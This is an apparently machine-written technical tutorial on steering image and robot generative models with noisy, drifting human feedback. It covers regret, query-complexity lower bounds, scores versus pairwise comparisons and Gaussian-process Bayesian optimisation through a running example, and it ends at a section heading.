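# Steering generative models by a person's reactions: derivative-free optimisation with noisy and changing human feedback

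## The problem: an objective that only a person can evaluate

Derivative-free optimisation is the study of how to find the best input to a function using only its values, when its slopes are unavailable. Engineers use it to tune simulators that return one number per run. The same methods can steer a generative model (a system that produces images, text or sound), with a person in the simulator's place. The system shows some outputs, the person reacts, and a search procedure uses the reaction to choose what to show next.

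*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. Alice wants a picture of the street where she grew up. After rewriting her prompt several times, she has something fairly close, but then rewording stops helping. There are far more images than descriptions, so any one prompt fits many pictures, and Alice has only everyday words for the pitch of a roof or the colour of the evening light. Yet if she sees four new images side by side, she can still point to the one nearest her memory. The paper's system, MultiBO, searches using only these choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, similarly observes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

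### Stating it as an optimisation problem

Let z be the list of numbers that the search may change, and G(z) the output that the generator makes from them. Call z the code. Let f be the evaluator's hidden utility, a function that assigns to every output how much the evaluator values it. The task is then to

maximise f(G(z)) over z, seeing only y = f(G(z)) + ε,

where y is the score the person gives and ε is a random error with standard deviation σ, the noise level. The function f is a black box: the search can have it evaluated at chosen points, by asking, but has no formula for it.

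Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step, so the same z can produce different pictures on different runs. Writing G(z) as a function therefore assumes a fixed starting noise.

A larger assumption is that f exists at all. Lambert reports that some behavioural economists doubt whether people have preferences in this sense, rather than habits and norms that an observer summarises as preferences. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) discusses the logical difficulty that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If Alice does this and means it each time, no set of scores for the three images can reproduce her choices. The usual response is to treat one of the three answers as a mistake.

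As a running example, suppose that Alice's generator has n = 8 adjustable parameters, each a slider from 0 to 1, and that she will answer T = 50 questions before she loses patience. Fifty is realistic, since Rajagopalan and colleagues give it as the typical limit for their users. Suppose also that her utility is on a scale from 0 to 10 and that σ = 1, so her scores are typically off by a point. Trying only the lowest and highest settings of every slider, in all combinations, would already take 2⁸ = 256 images.

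### Why there is no gradient to follow

Modern machine learning runs on gradients. If a computer can calculate how the objective changes with each input, it can change all the inputs at once in the direction that helps. For Alice's problem the chain rule splits that calculation in two:

∇f(G(z)) = J(z)ᵀ · ∇f(x), evaluated at x = G(z).

J(z) is the table of how each value in the image changes with each slider. ∇f(x) is the list of how Alice's utility changes with each value in the image.

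The first factor can be computed. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) calculated gradients backwards through all 50 sampling steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator. They used these gradients to adjust the model's weights, but they also describe an earlier method, DOODL, that differentiates through the sampler with respect to the starting noise, which is a code in the sense used here. The second factor could also be computed in their experiments because the evaluator was a differentiable neural network, such as one that rates the beauty of images from 1 to 10.

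When Alice takes the network's place, the second factor is missing. To supply it for a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, she would have to say how much happier a slight change in each of its 786,432 values would make her. Her utility may be perfectly smooth, but nobody observes its slope, so the chain rule can't be applied through her even if the generator is differentiable. The same holds if the feedback comes from her body. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) guides image generation by electrical signals from the scalp, and treats the brain as a non-differentiable function with noisy output.

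The search could estimate the gradient by asking the person to score the current image, moving one slider by a small amount h, asking for a new score, and dividing the difference by h. Doing this for all eight sliders takes nine scores, so 50 questions allow only five gradient estimates. These estimates are also noisy. The difference between two scores has an error of √2·σ, and dividing by h makes it √2·σ/h. With σ = 1 and h = 0.1, the error is about 14 points per unit of slider travel, on a utility scale only 10 points long. A larger h reduces the error, but then the quotient no longer measures the local slope.

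Clark and colleagues' comparison gives some idea of how much a gradient helps. A reinforcement learning method that used only scores reached 7.4 on the beauty scale after 50,000 queries, and their gradient method was more than 200 times faster on this task. Both methods adjusted a model's weights, which is a much larger search than Alice's eight sliders, so the ratio does not carry over to her. Still, 50,000 queries are feasible for a network but not for Alice.

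### What the evaluator can supply

A query is one request for feedback. Showing Alice four images and asking which is closest is one query, although the generator runs four times. Her answer may be scalar feedback, which is a number for a single output, such as a 6 for this street. It may instead be a comparison, such as preferring the left street to the right one. According to Ou and colleagues, people are poor at absolute judgements, so ratings tend to be badly calibrated, whereas comparisons are easier to give but each conveys less, so a search needs more of them to reconstruct f.

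Errors enter comparisons as well. If Alice's impression of each image is its true utility plus an independent, normally distributed error, then

P(she picks A over B) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2·σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the running example, an image that is truly one point better wins only about 76% of the time, and one that is two points better about 92%. Near the end of a search, when all the candidates are good, her answers approach coin tosses. Many systems replace Φ with the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley–Terry model of choice. In both versions, adding the same constant to every utility changes nothing, so comparisons alone can never reveal whether Alice likes all the images or hates them all.

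Scores and choices are explicit feedback, which the evaluator gives deliberately, for example by pressing thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a reaction that she does not intend as a judgement, such as looking at the left image for three seconds longer than the right. Implicit feedback is more plentiful. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever give a language model feedback such as a thumbs-up, whereas everyone who reads a long answer has to scroll through it. However, using implicit feedback requires a decoder, a trained model that turns the reaction into an estimated score or choice, and the decoder's mistakes add to the evaluator's own.

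Noise and drift look alike in a log of answers but call for different remedies. With noise, Alice gives the same picture a 6 and, a minute later, a 7, though she hasn't changed her mind. Averaging repeated answers reduces it. With drift, her utility changes, or her way of expressing it does. At question 5 she wants the street in sunshine, but by question 30 she has seen it in the rain and remembers that it was always wet. Averaging those two answers gives a compromise she never wanted. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey of how image generators take account of what people want, Yan and Cheng (2026) write that users often clarify their goals by generating, looking and revising. If so, some drift is a sign that the loop is working, but Ou and colleagues point out that the standard methods for learning from choices assume a fixed utility.

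### Keeping score

Regret measures how much utility the search loses relative to the best available image. Suppose the best image that the eight sliders can produce is worth 9 to Alice. Showing her an image worth 5 adds 4 to the regret, and the total over the whole session is the cumulative regret. Simple regret counts only the image she ends up with. If that image is worth 8, the simple regret is 1, however many worse images she saw first. An image of the street exactly as she remembers it would be worth 10, but if no setting of the sliders produces it, a search that ends on the image worth 9 still has zero simple regret.

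Regret is harder to define for comparisons, because each query shows at least two images. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), a paper on learning from pairwise choices, gives the two usual definitions. Average regret is the best available utility minus the mean utility of the pair, and weak regret is the best available utility minus that of the better image in the pair. If the best available utility is 9 and the pair has utilities of 5 and 8, average regret is 2.5 and weak regret is 1. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) points out that average regret falls to zero when the search compares the best option with itself, even though that comparison provides no information. For Alice, who will keep one picture, simple regret is the natural measure. Cumulative regret matters more when every bad output is a burden, as it is for someone who has to listen to each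 piece of music to the end.

Methods commonly have to achieve sub-linear cumulative regret, meaning that the average regret per query tends to zero as the number of queries, T, grows. A method with this property eventually settles on the best option, but Alice stops after 50 queries, which may be too few for that to happen.

### Two ways to search

The review *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) divides the classical methods by how they use the function values they collect. Some build a model of the function and use it to choose the next point, while others choose the next point by comparing the values directly. Searches that rely on a person's evaluations divide in much the same way.

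A surrogate-guided search keeps a statistical model of f that is quick to evaluate and refits it after every answer. For any setting of the sliders, this surrogate predicts Alice's utility and usually gives a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. The search makes its next query where the predicted utility is high or the uncertainty is large. With a probabilistic surrogate this is Bayesian optimisation, and the version that learns from comparisons is preferential Bayesian optimisation. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) states the aim as finding the optimum with as few pairwise comparisons as possible, which is what is needed with a budget of 50. The method saves comparisons by assuming that similar settings have similar utilities. Without that assumption, the surrogate could not predict Alice's utility for an image she has not seen.

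Evolution strategies do not need the surrogate. They sample a handful of variants around the current setting, move towards those the person ranks higher, and repeat. The person does not have to give scores. People have steered similar searches for decades under the name of interactive evolution. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) describes this as replacing the usual fitness function with a human who selects candidates, and notes the chronic problem that people tire after relatively few generations. *Diffusion Crossover* (2026) presents a related method that recombines selected images instead of sampling around one point. In its examples, a user looking for a thick, bold "5" had a population dominated by thick-stroked digits by the sixth generation, and one looking for a cushioned L-shaped sofa had consistent L-shapes by the seventh, though the cushions still varied. These examples do not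 measure success rates, but they suggest that coarse features respond to selection sooner than fine ones.

### How this differs from training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT, also begins with people choosing between outputs. In the standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons from many labellers over many prompts and fit a reward model, a network that predicts which output people would prefer. Finally, without further input from the labellers, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. Collecting good comparisons can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions.

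For images, a reward model also supplies the missing gradient. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) includes this as an explicit step, training a differentiable substitute first when the feedback is not differentiable. But the resulting gradient is that of the substitute's score, not of the person's reaction. When Clark and colleagues optimised their generator for high beauty scores, the images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. A reward model trained on the judgements of thousands of strangers also captures a good deal about what people find attractive but contains no information about Alice's street.

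Here, one person gives feedback during the search, which finds a setting of z for that person and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Yan and Cheng similarly distinguish model-level optimisation, which changes how a model behaves from then on, from generation-level optimisation, which changes only the current output.

Alice's loop and RLHF share some mathematics, since a surrogate of her utility can use the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model. But RLHF depends more on its model being accurate. The surrogate's proposals go straight back to Alice, so if it overrates some region of the slider space, her next answer can correct it. During the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, no person checks the outputs, although developers often run several rounds with fresh comparisons. Alice's loop has a different weakness, which is that there are no other labellers to average out her mistakes.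 Sometimes a single click serves both the user's own search and later training. Lambert notes that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, shows several images for each prompt and uses people's selections to fine-tune later models.

The empirical question is whether a few dozen reactions from one person, some of them not deliberate, can steer a generative model to something that person wants. Convergence theorems typically assume a fixed utility, well-behaved errors and as many queries as needed, so the theoretical question is which of their guarantees still hold when the evaluator is human.

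## Choosing what to search over and budgeting the answers

So far Alice's eight sliders have simply been there. In practice somebody has to decide which numbers z contains, and this decision fixes both the images that the search can reach and the number of answers it will need. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two effects by splitting a person's total loss of utility:

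best imaginable − obtained = (best imaginable − best producible) + (best producible − obtained).

They call the first bracket the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. The steerability gap is the same as simple regret. In the earlier example with Alice, the values are 10, 9 and 8, so each gap is 1.

A bigger search space narrows the first gap and tends to widen the second. Vafa and colleagues showed this by restricting an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, to a handful of random seeds, the numbers that determine its starting noise. With fewer seeds, people trying to reproduce one of the model's own images got closer to it, but the model could no longer come as close to images from other generators.

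### Four search spaces

The dimensions below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is small by current standards.

| What the search changes | Rough dimension | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | No fixed number; a sequence of up to about 75 word pieces | Whatever words can pick out |
| Latent code: starting noise | 16,384 | Other images that fit the same prompt |
| Latent code: prompt embedding (the numbers that encode the prompt) | 59,136 | Also meanings that lie between wordings |
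| A few edit parameters | 2 to a few dozen | Only the changes that the designer provided for |
| Model weights | 860 million | Also outputs that the original model almost never produces |

Most people today search over prompt text, and they don't search it well. In the main study by Vafa and colleagues, 277 people each had five attempts to reproduce a picture by prompting one of ten image generators. The picture always came from the generator the person was using, so the producibility gap was zero. Separate raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

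A language model rewrote people's first prompts without seeing the goal or any of the results. With the same number of tries, the best of its rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement that people achieved. People's improvement therefore overstates how much they were steering, since about half of it could come from generating more images and keeping the best.

Even if Alice described her street perfectly, the generator could still produce a different one. In 54% of cases, raters thought a person's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the generator made from it.

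### Picking images instead of rewriting prompts

In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues recruited 500 people to compare rewriting prompts with choosing among suggested images. Everyone used Stable Diffusion 1.4, saw a goal image and began by writing a prompt. One group then revised the prompt as before. The other group could no longer edit the prompt. In each round, they saw two variations of their current image and either chose one or kept the image they had. Both groups ended with their fifth image.

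The system made each variation by mixing the current starting noise z with fresh random noise ε:

z′ = ((1 − s)·z + s·ε) / √((1 − s)² + s²).

A small s gives a near-copy of the current image, and s = 1 gives an unrelated sample for the same prompt. The denominator keeps the noise variance unchanged, so the generator still receives the kind of input it was trained on.

In one version of image steering, the step size s was random. For the other, the researchers learned in advance which step sizes work best in each round. This needed no human answers because they used 60,000 simulated sessions, in which a program took the user's place and always picked the suggestion closest to the goal. The program measured closeness with DreamSim, a neural network that estimates how similar two images look to people.

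When the goals came from ordinary image captions, rewriting prompts raised DreamSim similarity by an average of 0.025 between the first and last image. Picking suggested images raised it by 0.040 with random step sizes and 0.053 with learned ones. For geometric tile patterns, which are hard to put into words, rewriting raised it by 0.029, and picking raised it by 0.053 with random steps and 0.072 with learned ones. Picking with learned steps therefore gained a little more than twice as much as rewriting. For the caption goals, the last image scored higher than the first in 74% of sessions with picking and 55% with rewriting.

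The direction of this result is believable, but I would not rely on the ratio, since the standard error of the 0.025 is 0.010. The gains are also small. Attempts in the main study had an average similarity to their goals of about 0.65, so another 0.05 closes only a small part of the gap. DreamSim was used both to train the step sizes and to score the outcome, which may have inflated the learned version's results. Participants could also see the goal, while Alice has only a memory. Still, they made measurable progress in a 16,384-dimensional space with four choices each, which needs explaining given the theorems below.

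### Targets the model almost never produces

Changing the starting noise of a frozen model can only select among things that the model already does. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, studied what happens when the target lies outside that range. Their generative models produce robot movements, not pictures, and their method changes the weights. It repeats four steps:

1. The robot makes a batch of attempts at its task.
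2. The user picks out the best ones, for example the 40% in which the arm lifted the object highest.
3. The model trains in two modes, one on the preferred attempts and one on all the successful attempts so far.
4. The next batch comes from a combination of the modes, p_new(τ) ∝ p(τ)·(p⁺(τ)/p(τ))^w, where τ is a movement, p is its probability in the general mode and p⁺ its probability in the preferred mode.

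With w = 1, the robot would only imitate the preferred attempts. Rho and colleagues set w = 5 for their large robot model, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the preferred attempts from the rest. If the preferred attempts lifted slightly higher, the next batch can contain lifts higher than any before, and the user again picks the highest.

On a real arm, three rounds of 50 labelled attempts raised the object's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, and the arm still completed the task more than 90% of the time in most rounds. In simulation, the researchers also tested a method that leaves the model frozen and searches over its noise. It barely changed what the robot did on tasks that required new behaviour. This is the most direct evidence here that the result a person wants can lie beyond what a search over codes can reach, though it comes from robot arms.

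Pushing further lowered the success rate, to roughly 30% in one simulated task. The results also depended on the starting model. One trained on varied lifting heights reached about 24 cm with over 85% success, while one trained on a narrow range around the same average reached only about 20 cm and succeeded about half the time.

PrefPI's result with 150 labels is less encouraging for Alice than it looks. In the simulated tasks, the rankings came from measured height or speed, so the "user" never made a mistake, and wanting "higher" is much simpler than wanting a particular street. The 150 labels could train 467 million weights only because the person's choices selected the training examples and ordinary gradients were used to fit the weights. The result therefore doesn't show that 150 labels would be enough to search the weights without gradients, as some evolution strategies do.

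### Why noise is costly without gradients

A central difference improves on the one-sided slope estimate described earlier. Alice scores one image a distance δ above the slider's current setting and one the same distance below it:

slope ≈ (y₊ − y₋) / (2δ).

The independent errors in the two scores give the estimate a noise variance of 2σ²/(2δ)² = σ²/(2δ²), so halving the spacing quadruples it.

Widening the spacing adds bias instead. By Taylor's theorem the bias is at most Mδ²/6, where M is the largest third derivative of the utility between the two settings. Adding the squared bias to the variance and minimising gives the best spacing:

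δ = (3σ/M)^(1/3).

But nobody knows M for Alice, and the answer depends heavily on it. Take σ = 1 and suppose first that her utility along the slider is 5 + 2·sin(πz), which has a single gentle hump. The true slope at z = 0.3 is 3.7.

- With δ = 0.02 the standard deviation of the estimate is 35, and it has the wrong sign 46% of the time.
- With δ = 0.1 the standard deviation is 7 and the sign is wrong 30% of the time.
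- With δ = 0.3 it is 2.4 and the sign is wrong only 9% of the time.

Now suppose that Alice likes both low and high settings but not the middle, so her utility is 5 + 2·sin(3πz). At the same point, the slope is −18. The wide spacing, δ = 0.3, straddles a peak and gives an average slope estimate of −2, with the wrong sign 20% of the time. The spacing of 0.1 gives the wrong sign less than 2% of the time. Neither spacing is safe for both utilities, and a central difference on all eight sliders takes 16 scores, which leaves few for finding out which utility is hers.

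Averaging repeated scores helps if their errors are independent. If the errors are only known to be bounded, they may all lean the same way, and averaging may not reduce them. *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods* (Chaudhry and Scheinberg, 2025) bounds the gradient error of one-sided differences by √n·Lδ/2 + 2√n·e/δ, where n is the number of dimensions searched, δ is the spacing between the points compared, L limits how fast the slope changes, and e is the largest error in a score. Increasing δ raises the first term and lowers the second. At the best spacing, the bound is still 2√(nLe), however many times Alice answers.

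### A lower bound for every search method

Finite differences might just be a poor way to use noisy scores. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved that no method escapes the problem. They consider strongly convex functions, which in terms of utility means a single rounded peak: moving a distance r from the peak loses at least τr²/2, for some fixed τ > 0. They also assume that the slope never changes abruptly. These are about the friendliest conditions one could ask for. Nevertheless, for n ≥ 8 and sufficiently large T, every method has an expected error of at least

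c·(nσ²/T)^(1/2)

on some function in the class, where c is a constant that does not depend on n or T. A method that sees noisy gradients achieves an error proportional to 1/T on the same class.

A rough calculation explains the gap. Detecting an effect of size q through noise σ takes about σ²/q² answers. At distance r from the peak, the slope is about τr but the lost utility is about τr²/2, which is far smaller when r is small. With T answers, a search that measures slopes can keep improving until τr is about σ/√T, where the lost utility is about σ²/(2τT). A search that measures only scores has to detect the lost utility itself, so it stalls when that loss is about σ/√T.

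The proof turns the search into a guessing game:

1. Draw a small box in slider space, extending a distance a either side of its centre along each slider. Imagine many possible Alices with identically shaped peaks, each at a different corner of the box. A standard result from coding theory provides at least 2^(n/8) corners of which any two differ in at least n/8 coordinates.
2. Inside the box, the utilities of any two of these Alices differ by at most 2τna². With Gaussian noise, the information in T scores for telling one from the other is at most T·(2τna²)²/(2σ²).
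3. Naming the right Alice among 2^(n/8) takes information proportional to n. Make the box just small enough that T scores can't supply it, which happens when τna² is proportional to √(nσ²/T).
4. Any method then picks a wrong corner with a probability that stays above a fixed level. A wrong corner costs utility proportional to τna², and hence to √(nσ²/T).

The weak point of this argument is that it limits questions to images inside a box that shrinks as T grows, whereas Alice's sliders keep their full range. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shamir, 2012) shows that if the utility is exactly quadratic and the range is fixed, a search can achieve an error of order n²/T by using questions about settings far from the peak, where two candidate Alices differ by an amount proportional to a rather than a². For peaks of other shapes, Shamir constructed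 examples in which distant questions do not help and the best achievable error is of order √(n²/T). This dependence on n is worse than in the 2012 bound, and it is exact, since a known method attains it.

The two kinds of regret also fall at different rates in Shamir's quadratic case. The final error can fall as n²/T, but the average regret over the whole session can't fall faster than √(n²/T), because the informative questions are about bad outputs. A search that only shows Alice pictures she is likely to enjoy will be slower to learn what she likes best.

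Smoother utilities allow somewhat faster progress. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, settled how much faster: with smoothness of order β > 2 (roughly, the number of well-behaved derivatives), the best achievable worst-case error is of order

min{1, (n²/T)^((β−1)/β)}.

As β grows, the exponent rises from ½ towards 1, but n² doesn't change. The worst-case error doesn't fall until T reaches the order of n².

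### What this means for a budget

At the √(n²/T) rate, halving the error takes four times as many answers, so Alice would have to answer 200 questions instead of 50. If the utility is very smooth, the factor falls from four towards two.

Dimension has a larger effect on the number of answers needed. Going from 8 to 512 dimensions multiplies the minimum number by 64, according to the bound of Jamieson and colleagues. Under Shamir's exact rate, the number grows by a factor of 64² = 4,096, which turns 50 answers into about 205,000. At that rate, if Alice can do without four of her eight sliders, she can reach the same accuracy with a quarter of the answers. Dropping sliders is the easiest way for a designer to reduce the number of answers, provided that Alice doesn't care about the ones dropped.

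These theorems are useful for such ratios but not for setting the budget itself. The 2012 theorem leaves its constant c unspecified, but the proof contains an explicit one. With n = 8, σ = 1 and T = 50, it gives a guaranteed error of at least 0.0002 points on Alice's ten-point scale, which is too small to help set a budget. The theorem also holds only for sufficiently large T. The n² threshold of Zhang and colleagues is 64 for eight sliders, slightly above Alice's 50 answers, but they fix the noise and the curvature at standard values that may not match hers. For the 16,384 numbers of the starting noise, the threshold is 268 million, so 50 answers are far too few whatever the constants.

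People in the steerability study made modest progress with four choices, measured as improvement over the first image. The theorems concern a harder goal, which is getting close to the best of all possible starting noises for the hardest utility in the class. The generator also helped considerably, because every image it suggested was plausible for the prompt.

Another possible reason is that people care about far fewer things than the code has numbers. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) analyses a search much like the one in that study, which takes a random step, asks which of the two points is better, and moves only if the new one wins. The paper assumes that the objective depends on just k combinations of the n numbers. Moving in any other direction doesn't change the utility, so the number of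 questions depends on k and not on n. The k combinations don't have to be identified in advance. If Alice cares only about the roof, the light and the width of the street, a large code may be workable. However, the guarantee requires her to be exactly indifferent to everything else, and random changes to a picture tend to disturb something she notices.

All the single-peak results also assume that Alice's utility has only one peak, but it may well have several. She might love the street in full sun and in heavy rain but dislike every overcast picture in between. The lower bounds still apply to her, since including harder utilities can't make the problem easier, but the upper bounds, which guarantee that some method attains the rate, no longer do. For utilities with several peaks, El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues guarantee only that the search approaches a stationary point, where the slope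 is close to zero. That could be a minor peak, where Alice would see that small changes make her picture worse but wouldn't learn that a much better one exists elsewhere.

### Scores or comparisons

The theorems so far take scores. Jamieson and colleagues also treat an evaluator who only says which of two options is better, and who is right with probability at least

½ + min{δ₀, μ·|f(A) − f(B)|^(κ−1)}.

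Here δ₀ and μ are positive constants (δ₀ is unrelated to the spacing δ), and κ describes what happens as the two options become nearly equal.

If κ = 1, the exponent is zero and Alice is equally reliable for every pair, however close. Any comparison can then be settled by asking her the same question a fixed number of times and taking the majority answer. The search can pick a slider, shrink the interval containing the best setting by a constant factor with each settled comparison, and move on to the next slider. The error falls exponentially, at a rate of roughly exp(−c√(T/n)) for their algorithm.

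If κ = 2, as with Gaussian errors, Alice's advantage over a coin toss is proportional to the difference in utility. When two images are one point apart, she is right 76% of the time, and the majority of nine repetitions is right about 95% of the time. When they are 0.1 points apart, she is right only 53% of the time, and the same reliability takes about 850 repetitions. The exponential rate no longer holds, and the lower bound becomes (n/T)^(1/2), up to a constant, as it is for scores. People surely find near-ties harder than clear cases, so κ = 1 is not a realistic model of Alice.

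Surprisingly, one-bit answers have the same rate in T as numerical scores. In the talk *Statistical Learning and Optimization Based on Comparative Judgments*, Nowak (2013) concludes that scores offer at best a small improvement, because the lower bound for scores is √(n²/T) and the comparison algorithm attains √(n³/T). But these bounds leave open the possibility that scores need only 1/n as many answers, and for Alice a factor of eight would not be small. More recently, Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026) prove in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* that comparisons keep the total regret to about √T for smooth, strongly convex losses, even when an adversary picks a new loss every round.

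All this assumes that scores and comparisons are equally noisy, but people are usually better at comparing. To score an image, Alice has to remember what a 6 meant ten images ago, whereas when she compares two images she can see both. If she is in a good mood, she likes both images more, and the difference between them stays the same.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts, five for each of three genres, judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities such as brushwork and composition. The experts judged the paintings once by rating them from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. Agreement among their rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.697 for ratings and 0.795 for comparisons. Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality.

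The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but comparisons kept their advantage when Zhao and colleagues equalised the numbers. I am less sure how far this carries over to Alice, because the test measured whether experts agree with one another, and Alice only has to agree with herself. Some of the ratings' disadvantage may also come from the five-point scale, which is coarse for 50 paintings.

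Scores do not necessarily contain more information than comparisons, even though two scores can be turned into a comparison but not the other way round. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that this would make scores more informative only if a comparison derived from two scores had the same errors as one that the person makes directly, and experiments show that it doesn't. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that the noise per answer was often significantly higher for scores across a variety of tasks, and that comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their own noise was low enough.

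In the running example, suppose the candidate images' utilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. A score with noise σ = 1 then conveys ½·log₂(1 + 2²/1²) ≈ 1.2 bits about the image. A comparison of two random candidates, with the same noise in each impression, conveys about 0.5 bits. If the comparison noise stays at 1, the two convey equal information when the score's noise reaches about 1.9, so comparisons are the better choice if Alice is about twice as noisy when she scores as when she compares.

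We can check her budget with the same arithmetic. Finding the best setting of eight sliders to within a tenth of their range means picking one of 10⁸ cells, which takes about 27 bits. Fifty comparisons between random candidates supply at most about 27 bits. But as the search narrows, the candidates become more alike and each comparison supplies less information. A pair that differs by one point yields 0.2 bits, and a pair that differs by 0.1 points yields 0.002. Fifty plain comparisons are therefore too few for that precision unless the search starts with some information about her utility. A statistical surrogate supplies some of this information through its assumption that similar settings have similar utility. Showing more images per question also helps, since a choice among four can convey up to 2 bits.

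Comparisons give a ranking but not the absolute level of the ratings. To recover that level, Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points, and stretched the ranking to fit them. In a similar way, Alice could mostly choose between options and occasionally score the current favourite. Her choices would guide the direction of the search, and her scores would show whether the favourite is a 5 or an 8, and so whether the remaining questions are worth asking her.

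## Searching with a statistical model of the evaluator

Fifty plain comparisons give too little information to find the best setting of eight sliders, so the search also needs assumptions about the utility. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) indicates how many scores a search needs when it assumes very little. If we know only that the utility changes by at most C points per unit of distance, guaranteeing a result within ε of the best takes (C/2ε)ⁿ scores for n sliders, even without noise. With C = 10 and ε = 1, that is 5 scores for one slider and 390,625 for eight. Bayesian optimisation drops this worst-case guarantee. It starts with a judgement about which utility functions are plausible and updates it after every answer.

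### The Gaussian process

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It treats the utilities at any finite set of slider settings as jointly normal. A designer specifies it with a prior mean m₀, the utility expected before Alice has answered anything, and a kernel k(z, z′), the covariance between the utilities at two settings. A common kernel is the squared exponential:

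k(z, z′) = v²·exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²)).

Here v is the prior standard deviation of the utility at any one setting, and ℓ is the length-scale, which determines how quickly the correlation between utilities falls as settings get further apart. With ℓ = 0.3, utilities at settings 0.3 apart have a correlation of 0.61, and those at settings 0.6 apart have a correlation of only 0.14. The choice of kernel is an assumption about how smooth the utility is. The squared exponential allows only very smooth functions, while the Matérn family has an extra parameter, ν, that allows rougher ones.

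Suppose Alice has scored some settings. Let y be the list of her scores, C the table of kernel values between every two settings she has scored, and k(z) the list of kernel values between a new setting z and each of those. The utility at z then has a normal distribution with mean and variance

m(z) = m₀ + k(z)ᵀ(C + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m₀)

s²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(C + σ²I)⁻¹k(z).

In the mean, y − m₀ is the difference between each score and the prior mean, and k(z) gives more influence to scores from settings near z. The inverse matrix keeps two neighbouring scores from counting as separate evidence, and the σ² inside it reduces the influence of all scores when Alice's scores are noisy. The variance starts at its prior value, k(z, z), and falls by the amount that the scores explain. The variance formula doesn't contain y, so the model's uncertainty depends on which images Alice scored but not on the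 scores she gave.

### One update by hand

Suppose Alice has a single slider, with m₀ = 5, v = 2, ℓ = 0.3 and σ = 1. She gives a 4 at setting 0.2, a 7 at 0.5 and a 6 at 0.8. The departures from the prior mean are −1, 2 and 1, and C + σ²I is

| | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 5.00 | 2.43 | 0.54 |
| **0.5** | 2.43 | 5.00 | 2.43 |
| **0.8** | 0.54 | 2.43 | 5.00 |

Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by the departures gives the three scores weights of −0.53, 0.70 and −0.08. The last weight is slightly negative, although its score of 6 is above the prior mean, because the nearby 7 had raised the model's prediction to slightly more than 6.

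To predict the utility at 0.6, we need its kernel values with the three scored settings, which are 1.64, 3.78 and 3.20. The mean is then 5 − 0.87 + 2.63 − 0.26 ≈ 6.51. Repeating the calculation elsewhere gives:

| Setting | Mean m | Standard deviation s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 6.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 6.51 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 6.08 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 5.38 | 1.37 |

The model treats the 7 as a noisy rating and estimates 6.30 there. The highest mean in the table is at 0.6, which Alice has never seen.

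### Choosing the next image

An acquisition function scores each setting by how useful the person's reaction to it would be, and the search tests the highest-scoring setting next. Always choosing the setting with the highest predicted mean tends to leave the search stuck on a minor peak, while always choosing the one with the highest variance explores the whole range, including parts that are clearly bad.

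Expected improvement is the average amount by which the new setting would beat the current best utility, f*, counting a failure to beat it as zero. For a normal distribution it equals

EI(z) = (m − f*)·Φ(u) + s·φ(u), with u = (m − f*)/s,

where φ is the normal density. With noisy scores nobody knows f* exactly, and a simple substitute is the highest mean among the settings already tried, here 6.30. The expected improvement is then 0.43 at setting 0.6 and 0.20 at setting 1.0, so the search would show Alice 0.6.

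The upper-confidence-bound rule chooses the setting with the largest m(z) + √β·s(z), an optimistic estimate of its utility. Raising β increases exploration. With √β = 1, setting 0.6 has a higher value than setting 1.0, 7.3 against 6.7. They tie at 8.1 when √β = 2, and with √β = 3 setting 1.0 has the higher value, 9.5 against 8.9.

### Learning from choices

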